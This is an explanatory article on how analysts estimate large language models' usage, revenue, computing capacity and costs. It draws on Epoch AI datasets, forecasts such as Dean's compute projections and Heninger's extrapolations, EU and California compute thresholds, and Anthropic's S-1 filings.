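# Estimating the use, revenue, computing power and cost of large language models

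## The quantities, their units and who collects them

A large language model is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce text, software code and other output on request. OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini) sell access to such models and also offer some access for free. Measuring this activity means estimating how many people use the models and how heavily, what the developers earn, how much computing hardware they run, and what it costs. The companies publish some of these numbers, but irregularly and using their own definitions. Outsiders fill the gaps with calculations and with data from press reports, surveys, chip sales and building permits.

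### Training, inference and tokens

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, by running the model over text and adjusting them until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it, but inference continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number and length of their requests. Developers also run many experiments that never become products, and most accounts group these with training as "research and development". Research and development took the larger share of OpenAI's computing in 2024, and the split with inference was about even in 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021 that keeps most of the public databases on this subject.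 A company's total computing power is therefore a poor guide to how much of it serves users.

The unit of inference is the token, a piece of text that in English averages about three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word answer takes roughly 1,000 tokens. Counts normally include both the text a user sends and the text the model returns. Engineers state serving speed in tokens per second, either per chip or per user. A chip produces the most tokens overall when it serves many customers at once, but each customer then receives them more slowly, according to Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*.

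### Active users

Weekly active users are the distinct people who used a product at least once in a given week. Daily and monthly active users are defined the same way for a day and a month. There is no fixed factor for converting one into another. If 100 people open a chatbot each day, it could have anywhere from 100 weekly users, if the same people return every day, to 700, if nobody returns within the week.

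Message and token counts, unlike user counts, can be added across days, so dividing a weekly total by seven gives a daily average. *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), the guide to Epoch AI's company database, therefore converts message and token counts to a daily basis but leaves user counts in whatever period the company chose. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), ChatGPT had passed 700 million weekly users by August 2025 and was handling more than three billion messages a day. That is about 30 messages per weekly user per week, but the number of people who sent messages on any given day can't be calculated from these two figures.

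A user count also depends on which products the company includes. Epoch AI highlights general-purpose chatbots in its charts and leaves aside narrower features such as the AI Overviews in Google's search results, which reach people who never chose to open a chatbot.

### Revenue, price and cost

Annualized revenue, or run rate, is the revenue of a short recent period scaled up to a year. Often this is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* (2026), a Reuters report published by KSL. On that basis, an annualized $50 billion means about $4.2 billion in a month. The choice of period matters a lot for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $11.5 billion, or $46 billion when multiplied by four, but its annualized revenue crossed $65 billion in July.

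Annual recurring revenue is a slightly narrower measure because it leaves out one-off sales. Epoch AI expects the two measures to be close for most AI companies, and people use the abbreviation ARR for both.

Revenue can also be reported gross or net. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider (a company that rents out computers). Anthropic's method allows it to record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, and the choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. The provider's cut averages about 16% at Anthropic, according to the Reuters analysis carried by KSL.

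Along a supply chain, the price one firm charges becomes a cost to the firm that buys from it. The "chip cost" in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is the price the final customer pays for a chip, which is well above the cost of making it. The buyer also needs servers, networks and a building. A cloud company that has paid for all this rents the capacity to a developer, for whom the rent is an annual expense. Adding that rent to the cloud company's construction spending would count the same spending twice, because the rent pays for the construction. The developer then charges its customers, usually per million tokens. A fall in that price may reflect cheaper computing, but it may also mean that the seller has accepted a thinner margin or a loss.

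### Computing capacity and electrical power

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them has little meaning. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database amounts to this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

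The divisor is the H100's rated speed. "8-bit" refers to the short number format that developers now commonly use for training and inference. Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

These speeds are theoretical. Inference also depends on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data, so Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed a separate index that includes both. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated that the world's capacity for agentic inference (models carrying out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents may therefore understate how quickly the ability to serve users is growing.

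Electricity is the other common measure of capacity, and it is measured at three levels. Chip power is the rated power of the chips alone. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as processors, memory and networking. Facility power adds cooling and electrical losses for the whole site. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.74 to get IT power for servers other than Nvidia's. It then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or 1.4 for other operators, to get facility power. With these multipliers, chips rated at 100 megawatts imply 174 megawatts of IT power and about 210 to 240 megawatts of facility power. If a press release mentions "a gigawatt" without specifying the level, an estimate based on it could be off by a factor of two.

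All three levels describe capacity, the most power a site can draw. According to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, average consumption is typically 60–80% of that because of idle time and maintenance.

### Disclosed, reported and estimated figures

A disclosed figure comes from the company itself. OpenAI has said that its computing fleet drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It is the only leading developer to have published such a series.

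Reported figures come from journalists with inside sources. For example, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors an annualized revenue figure of just under $50 billion for September 2026. KSL notes that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

An estimated figure is an outsider's calculation. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, meaning that it gave a 90% probability to the true value being in that range. These figures come from a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible values. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) uses the middle result as the central estimate and leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results to get the interval. It says that setting the inputs involves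 some guesswork.

Most estimates use disclosed or reported figures, and Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing power start from the gigawatts OpenAI disclosed. Dividing that electrical power by Epoch AI's estimates gives about 1,900 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2023 and about 1,100 two years later, as newer chips did more work per watt. Using electricity as a direct proxy for computing power would therefore show a nine- or tenfold rise over those two years, whereas Epoch AI estimates a 17-fold rise.

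### The public collections

Four of Epoch AI's datasets follow the same chips through successive stages, so adding their totals together would count some chips more than once. If Nvidia sells a chip to the cloud company Oracle, which installs it at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and rents it to OpenAI, that chip falls within the scope of all four datasets.

The chip sales dataset estimates how many AI chips the main designers have delivered. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the dataset lists Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia, and describes every figure as an estimate because the designers seldom publish exact sales. A delivered chip may not be installed yet. When Epoch AI works out which chips a data center holds, it assumes a deployment lag of one quarter between sale and first use. The sales figures also do not explicitly subtract retired chips.

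Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns those chips to the companies that own them. It covers the large US cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and it attributes ownership informally rather than by strict legal criteria. Ownership is a poor measure of use because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity, and much of Google's goes to outside customers or to parts of the company other than its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The chip users dataset, which opened in September 2026, covers use directly for five US developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. It includes no Chinese developers so far.

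The data center dataset covers 99 individual sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts and a facility power of 20.4 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that these sites held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. This interval is too wide to scale the 99 sites up to a world total with much confidence. A newer collection, dated October 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, uses customs records to divide AI computing among countries and assigns 72% of the capacity added since 2022 to the United States.

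According to Epoch AI's summary, the models dataset lists more than 3,200 machine learning systems from 1950 onward, with the computation, data and hardware used to train each one. It does not cover how much anyone uses a model after training. The unit of training computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. FLOP measure the amount of work done, while H100-equivalents measure how fast a fleet of chips could work. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* republishes part of the collection and lets readers separate values that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated.

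The company database covers revenue and use for 11 developers, up from seven in September 2025. Epoch AI's field guide counts 74 revenue reports, 60 funding rounds, 51 staff counts, 51 usage reports and 14 reports of spending on computing. Among the usage reports, 34 give active users, 12 give tokens and nine give messages, so public data cover how many people use these products much better than how much they use them. Some large developers are missing, including Alibaba, for which Epoch AI found too little data.

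The Stanford AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, compiles figures on research, investment, adoption and public opinion from many outside providers. It is more useful for a broad annual picture than for current numbers. Epoch AI is one of its sources, so agreement between the two on computing power may not be independent confirmation.

### One record in the company database

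Epoch AI illustrates its field guide with a record of the OpenAI revenue figure described above:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name of record | OpenAI September 50B |
| Company | OpenAI |
| Date (as of) | September 30, 2026 |
| Report date | September 8, 2026 |
| Source type | Media report |
| Notes | The $50 billion supersedes earlier reports of nearly $70 billion |
| Confidence | Likely |

The record's name includes the value, $50 billion. The fuller 2025 guide by You and colleagues also describes a value field that annualizes all revenue, so that monthly, quarterly and full-year revenue can share one chart. A type field distinguishes the three, which is necessary because OpenAI's $28 million for 2022 was money received over twelve months, while the $50 billion is an extrapolation.

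The as-of date is the date a figure describes. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew from $20 billion at the start of 2026 to nearly $50 billion in September, or around 10% a month, so getting the date wrong by one month noticeably distorts the growth rate. The report date is when the public learned of the figure, which anyone testing an old forecast needs to know. The two dates can be years apart. The database's figure of 50 million weekly ChatGPT users describes March 2023 but comes from a paper published in September 2025. Comparing the two dates also reveals an error in the revenue record, where the report date falls three weeks before the as-of date, which is impossible for a finished month. The press reported the $50 billion on October 8, so that is probably the intended report date.

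"Media report" here means information available only through the press, usually from an insider or from documents a journalist has seen. A newspaper's account of an official announcement would count as a company disclosure. A record can link to up to three sources, but only 17 of the 74 revenue reports have a second one.

The notes give context that doesn't fit in a single number. In this record, they explain that the earlier figure of almost $70 billion came from an analysis for investors, which included revenue that cloud partners had kept. Without that explanation, a reader who found $70 billion in a September article and $50 billion in the database might conclude that OpenAI's sales had fallen sharply within weeks.

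The confidence grade depends on the credibility of the source and the precision of the report. Epoch AI grades an entry "Confident" if it rests on official or primary sources with specific figures, "Likely" if it rests on credible secondary sources, such as news reports with insider sources, and "Uncertain" if it rests on weaker sources or doubtful claims. The figure of 50 million ChatGPT users comes from OpenAI's own paper, but Epoch AI graded it "Likely" after reading it off a chart with digitizing software and rounding it to the nearest five million. Even a "Confident" entry can be wrong, because companies sometimes make false claims, as Epoch AI warns. Unlike a 90% interval, a grade also gives no range for the true value.

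## What forecasters and governments use the numbers for

The importance of an error in such a record depends on how people use the number. Epoch AI built its company database for researchers, policymakers and the public. Forecasters project figures like these and later check their forecasts against newer figures. Governments have passed laws that use some of the same quantities.

### Inputs to forecasts

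*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human ability by the end of 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much computing power, money and electricity the leading companies would have during the scenario.

Dean started from an estimate that Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100-equivalents in 2023. Assuming this was about 60% of the market, Dean put the 2023 world total at 2 million, and estimated 2024 production at 5 million. Including older chips, Dean estimated the world's stock at 8.5 million at the end of 2024 and about 10 million in March 2025.

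Dean projected that stock forward using two growth rates. Chips of a given size become 1.35 times as fast each year, based on a historical trend from Epoch AI, and chip production, measured by area, grows 1.65-fold a year. Dean expected high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors, to limit production. Capacity for each would double every year, but the work would also become about 1.2 times harder. Together, the two rates give growth of about 2.25-fold a year, and 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027. Dean also expected the leading company's share of the total to grow 1.5-fold a year, so its computing power would grow about 3.4-fold.

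The revenue forecast was based on less evidence. Dean started from OpenAI's revenue of $1 billion in 2023 and about $4 billion in 2024, and assumed that growth would slow gradually to about threefold a year.

Dean also used a public usage figure to check a guess that OpenAI used an average of 75,000 H100s to serve customers in 2024. At 10% of their rated speed, those chips could process about 2 trillion tokens a day. The usage figure came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said in February 2024 that the company generated 100 billion words a day. Dean assumed that this output tripled by the middle of the year and then quadrupled as OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and added an equal number of input tokens. The average for the year was again about 2 trillion tokens a day. This agreement is weak evidence, because only the 100 billion words came from OpenAI, while Dean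 chose the 10%, the tripling and the quadrupling.

The table compares Dean's projections with later figures, including those in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) and *Leading AI companies*.

| Quantity | Dean's projection | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, H100-equivalents | 18 million at end of 2025, 40 million at end of 2026 | About 20 million in May 2026 |
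| Leading company's computing power, H100-equivalents | About 1.6 million from July 2025 to February 2026 | 1.74 million for OpenAI at end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) |
| Power per H100-equivalent, end of 2025 | About 830 watts, world average | About 1,100 watts at OpenAI |
| Leading company's spending on computing | $40 billion in 2026 | Nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Anthropic) |
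| Leading company's revenue | $45 billion in 2026 | $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and an annualized $65 billion in July (Anthropic) |

The hardware forecast was close. Steady growth between Dean's year-end figures would have put the world's stock at the equivalent of about 24 million H100s in late May 2026, so Epoch AI's figure of 20 million was about three months behind the forecast. The gap would be smaller if Epoch AI's figure described the end of March. The units are nearly the same, since both define an H100 by the same rated speed. But Dean's estimate of electricity per unit of computing was about a quarter below what OpenAI's disclosures imply. OpenAI's fleet may differ from the world average, but anyone using the forecast to plan power supply should allow for an underestimate of that size.

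Revenue grew faster than Dean projected. Anthropic's had been growing several-fold a year, and even if it stayed at its July rate through December, it would total at least $46 billion in 2026, slightly above Dean's figure for the year.

Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, extrapolated staff, capital and revenue to see whether AI companies might run out of investors' money before their revenue could cover their costs. Heninger took staff numbers from companies, the press and market research firms, and capital figures from public announcements of funding rounds. Heninger preferred calendar-year totals for revenue because companies publish annualized figures for only some months, and may well choose the flattering ones.

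Heninger then assumed that each series would keep growing at its past rate. By September 2025 OpenAI had raised about $62 billion, and its total was growing 2.2-fold a year. Anthropic had raised $30 billion, growing 3.5-fold, and xAI $22 billion, growing 3.3-fold. On these trends the three would have raised about $780 billion by July 2027, equal to more than 60% of the venture capital under management in the United States. By July 2033 their total would exceed the world's present wealth of about $500 trillion. Heninger, who called this extrapolation reckless, meant it to show that the trends must end unless AI itself creates much of the wealth.

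OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have so far raised roughly as much money as the trend implies, or more. Working back from Heninger's projections for July 2027 gives expected totals by February 2026 of about $95 billion for OpenAI, $48 billion for Anthropic and $44 billion for xAI. Adding the rounds in PitchBook's *Ranking the AI Giants* (2026) to Heninger's totals gives at least $172 billion for OpenAI, $60 billion for Anthropic and $42 billion for xAI. OpenAI's total may include money that investors had promised but not yet paid, as its previous round did.

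The companies' own projections predicted their revenue less accurately than the simple trend did. Heninger found that OpenAI's revenue was growing 3.2-fold a year, while OpenAI projected growth of about 1.5-fold a year, to between $100 billion and $125 billion in 2029. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue then rose slightly more than threefold, from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's "base case" was $12 billion for all of 2027, and it took in nearly that much in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Heninger had concluded that either the companies would earn more than they projected, as they did in 2026, or the growth of capital would soon have to stop.

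### Settling forecasts

To score a forecast, people have to agree beforehand on which number will settle it. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) is a question on a forecasting website about the three companies' combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025. In an early snapshot, seven forecasters had a median forecast of $15.7 billion and gave a 25% chance to anything above $29.8 billion. According to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic alone entered 2026 at $30 billion. Using publicly reported revenue makes the question possible to settle, but the answer then depends on what companies and journalists publish in time.

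Other forecasting questions use an official body's definition. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, regularly surveys AI researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. In one question, panelists predicted the world's capacity in "hyperscale" data centers, which the International Energy Agency defines as having 100 megawatts of capacity. The agency estimated that capacity at 36 gigawatts in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median forecasts for the end of 2030 of 92 gigawatts among experts and 86 among superforecasters. Dean had projected 62 gigawatts for AI by the end of 2027. His projection is hard to compare with the panel's forecasts because some hyperscale centers do little AI work and some AI centers are smaller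 than 100 megawatts.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including the author's own on the LEAP panel. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the stated interval, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. Most forecasters also underestimated AI use at work. They expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%.

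Some groups did better. In a survey that Epoch AI scored in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. How accurate forecasters appear therefore depends partly on which people and questions the scorer includes.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. Todd judged this too low because Epoch AI's database already showed $100 billion by July. Todd also noted that in *AI 2027* the largest AI company earned an annualized $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

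Todd's article appeared two weeks after the press corrected OpenAI's September figure from $70 billion to $50 billion. The correction does not change the result, because the sum did not include the $70 billion. In August, You and Bye had added just over $40 billion net for OpenAI to $65 billion for Anthropic. With the corrected September figure, the total is at least $115 billion.

A stricter test is to count Anthropic's revenue net of the cloud providers' share too. Subtracting about 16% from all of its revenue, which probably removes too much, lowers the $65 billion to about $55 billion. The July total for the two companies falls to just under $90 billion and the August total to about $95 billion. On this basis, they passed the superforecasters' figure perhaps a month later than Todd reported, but still months before the end of the year. The comparison with *AI 2027* also holds, since both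 companies were well above $38 billion in September on either basis.

The correction matters more for Todd's own forecast, a median of $225 billion for "frontier revenue" at the end of 2026. Todd already thought this might be too high. If the forecast covers the same two companies, they were $110 billion short of it in September with three months to go, rather than the $90 billion implied by the uncorrected figures.

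### Quantities named in law

The European Union's AI Act uses training computation to identify the models that need the closest supervision. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing such a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

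California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a threshold ten times as high. It defines a "frontier model" as one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer of such a model must publish certain information when releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, and faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

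Outsiders estimate training computation by multiplying the number of chips, their rated speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of the rated speed achieved. Dean estimated that 100,000 H100s running for four months at about 35% of their rated speed would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even if that estimate were twice the true value, a model trained this way would still be above both thresholds. But if an outsider's estimate for a model is 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations and could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true value could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the estimate can't show whether California's rules for frontier models apply.

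A developer has records of its own training runs, so its legal duties do not depend on outside estimates. An error in those estimates could still lead a regulator to question a company the rules don't cover or overlook one they do. It could also mislead lawmakers about how many developers a proposed threshold would cover. A developer that underestimates the total computing power it used, for example by leaving out fine-tuning, risks a penalty.

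The revenue threshold raises a different problem, because the press usually reports annualized revenue and the California law refers to a completed calendar year. Suppose a company's annualized revenue grows at a constant percentage rate from $100 million at the start of the year to $1 billion at the end. It will have received only about $390 million during the year, which is below the $500 million threshold. Poor data can also make it unclear whether a company meets the threshold. Heninger found estimates of Anthropic's 2024 revenue ranging from $200 million to $1 billion. Whether a company records partner sales gross or net could also decide a close case.

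### How accurate the figures need to be

Suppose a quantity stands at L today and multiplies by g every year. The time until it reaches a threshold T is:

years to threshold = ln(T ÷ L) ÷ ln(g)

If the true level today is twice the estimate, the quantity will reach the threshold ln(2) ÷ ln(g) years earlier than forecast, where g is the annual growth factor. At growth of 3x a year, that is about 7.6 months, however far away the threshold is. The shift shrinks as growth gets faster, from about ten months at the 2.25x a year that Dean projected for the world's chips to 3.6 months at 10x a year.

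An error in the growth rate compounds. If an analyst assumes growth of 3x a year and the truth is 2.5x, the projection is 20% too high after one year. After four years, the analyst expects an 81-fold increase, while the true increase is 39-fold. This error becomes larger than a twofold error in today's level after about 3.8 years. The current figure therefore matters most when estimating whether a company will cross a legal threshold next year, while the growth rate matters more for projections to 2030 or later.

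Growth rates often rest on few observations. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's revenue for 2023 and 2024 by fitting exponential growth to four reported monthly figures. If an analyst has only two figures, two years apart, and one is wrong by a factor of two, the estimated yearly growth will be off by a factor of about 1.4. True growth of 3x a year would then appear as 4.2x or 2.1x.

If a company always includes its partners' cut in its revenue, and that cut stays the same share of sales, the revenue figure is too high but the growth rate is right. Switching definitions partway through does more harm because it distorts the growth rate. OpenAI's annualized revenue was just over $40 billion in August 2026, so the figure of $70 billion for September implied growth of up to 75% in about a month. The corrected figure of $50 billion implies at most 25%.

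An earlier projection by Epoch AI shows how a forecast date can depend on growth rates. With Anthropic's revenue growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic might overtake OpenAI in mid-2026. At those rates, the ratio of Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's would grow 2.9-fold a year. If Anthropic's revenue had grown sevenfold a year instead, the ratio would have grown 2.1-fold, and catching up would have taken about 50% longer. Anthropic's growth accelerated, and figures from You and Bye imply that the two companies' revenues were about equal by the end of March 2026, though Anthropic's total included the cloud providers' share.

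### The case for shared data, and against it

Collecting these figures takes a lot of work, and people have duplicated it. Heninger and Epoch AI each assembled revenue, funding and staff figures for the leading companies in 2025 and released them at about the same time. A shared database spares the next forecaster that effort and lets people correct mistakes in public. Epoch AI's *AI companies* is free to reuse. It relies on public reports instead of proprietary databases so that readers can trace its sources, and Epoch AI invites them to report errors. Once the maintainers fix a record, everyone who downloads the data again gets the correction.

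Shared definitions may be the largest benefit. Two forecasters who disagree about OpenAI's revenue in 2028 may be defining revenue differently, for example as the calendar-year total or as December's revenue multiplied by 12. If both take their starting figure and definition from the same table, any remaining disagreement is about how revenue will change.

The objection is that everyone who uses the table repeats its mistakes. Suppose five forecasters separately estimate a company's revenue, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two. If their errors are independent, the geometric average of the five estimates will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.4. If all five copy the same record, their average is no more accurate than that record, and their agreement may give false confidence.

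A second collection of data can reveal differences that would otherwise go unnoticed, as it did with staff numbers. For OpenAI after 2023, the market research firms that Heninger used gave about twice as many employees as the press reports in Epoch AI's database. Extrapolated to July 2033, Heninger's data gave OpenAI 1.8 million employees and Anthropic 2.4 million, while Epoch AI's gave 180,000 and 9.4 million. Heninger could not explain the difference.

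Much of the evidence in this field comes from Epoch AI. Dean took the trend in chip efficiency from Epoch AI and compared starting estimates of company hardware with Epoch AI's ranges. Todd used Epoch AI's database to settle the revenue forecast. When Dean's projection of the world's chips comes close to Epoch AI's later estimate, the match is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent.

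Independent checks are most valuable for the few numbers on which many forecasts depend, such as the latest revenue of the two largest developers and the world's stock of chips. Forecasters don't each need to collect everything again. A second collector needs to use different original sources, because a database that copies the same press report will repeat any error in it.

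## Company statements, leaks and securities filings

Most original figures on what AI developers earn and spend come from company announcements, insiders who talk to journalists, or filings required by securities law. The people who release these figures have different reasons in each case, and they often define the figures differently.

### What companies choose to publish

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in a January 2026 blog post that annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Annualized Revenue Crosses $20 Billion In 2025*, which quotes Reuters, Friar linked this growth to the rise in OpenAI's computing capacity from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. The comparison suited OpenAI, which was raising money for more capacity. Friar also wrote that daily and weekly user numbers kept reaching new highs, but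 the Reuters account doesn't include those numbers, so a forecaster can use only the revenue and capacity figures.

An announced milestone such as $20 billion is only a lower bound. A leaked figure for the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion, 7% higher.

Companies also choose which months to talk about. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that annualized revenue rose more than 20% in July 2026, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. Executives have little reason to announce a month when growth stalled, so a growth rate calculated only from the months they announce may be too high.

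The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Developers disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use. Training computation and use are among the quantities that forecasters most want to know.

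### What reaches the press

Leaks vary a lot in quality, and one reported in June 2024 was about as detailed as a reader can hope for. The technology news site The Information reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff that annualized revenue was $3.4 billion. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati's *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* named the speaker and the audience, and defined the measure as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12.

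The Information reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had topped $25 billion in annualized revenue, citing an unnamed person familiar with the figure. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the figure but said Reuters could not verify it. In August, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report. The many articles that repeat either figure may all rely on one person.

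Insiders may talk because they own shares, want to raise money or compete with the company, and readers usually can't tell which motive applies. One exception is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic, a competitor, had 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses this figure to estimate Anthropic's chips, but with a wide margin of error because OpenAI may be biased.

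Knowing a source's motive is not enough to correct its number. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making Anthropic look small, yet other evidence suggests Anthropic was even smaller than OpenAI suggested. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations, including that Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in the year or that its chips were cheaper.

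### What a stock-market filing compels

A company selling shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on October 26, and Anthropic amended it on November 2 and November 10. The shares began trading later that month after a record $81.3 billion offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

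Investors can sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement. This gives a company good reason to report its numbers accurately and to list every risk its lawyers can identify. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's filing fill about 94 pages. Anthropic warns in the filing that its annualized revenue growth will slow, possibly sharply. Because such warnings offer legal protection, they are weak evidence of what managers expect.

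The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator, including the SEC, has passed judgment on the document's accuracy, and that the information may change. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2026 accounts are unaudited.

Anthropic's S-1 has three versions with different contents, so citations should give a date. The accounts in the October version stopped at June 30, and the total for purchase commitments was blank. The first amendment added the third quarter and the commitments, and the second added annualized revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that 26 days was too short to prepare full statements for the third quarter, and correctly expected the next amendment to include them. Some commentators suspected instead that Anthropic had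 left out the quarter to hide slow growth.

The filings give Anthropic's revenue as $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure for a year earlier, and $16.956 billion for the third quarter. The leaked third-quarter figure that Bloomberg had reported, $16.8 billion, was within 1% of the filed one. Revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Lower prices and contractual discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown about 52%, so use of the models probably grew faster than revenue.

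The filings also show that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, and most of the rest came from subscriptions. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue. Anthropic also estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33.2 billion in nine-month revenue, and some of it may disappear as enforcement tightens.

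Whether Anthropic made a profit in the first half of 2026 depends on the measure. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes. These notes are debt that can turn into shares, and their recorded value rises with the company's. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million. It also reported an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, before stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash.

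The cost of computing is more useful for estimating what AI costs to provide. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing cost was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or about 48 cents per dollar of revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments alone, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long-term contracts. The ratio of computing cost to revenue can therefore change between quarters even if the models need the same amount of computing.

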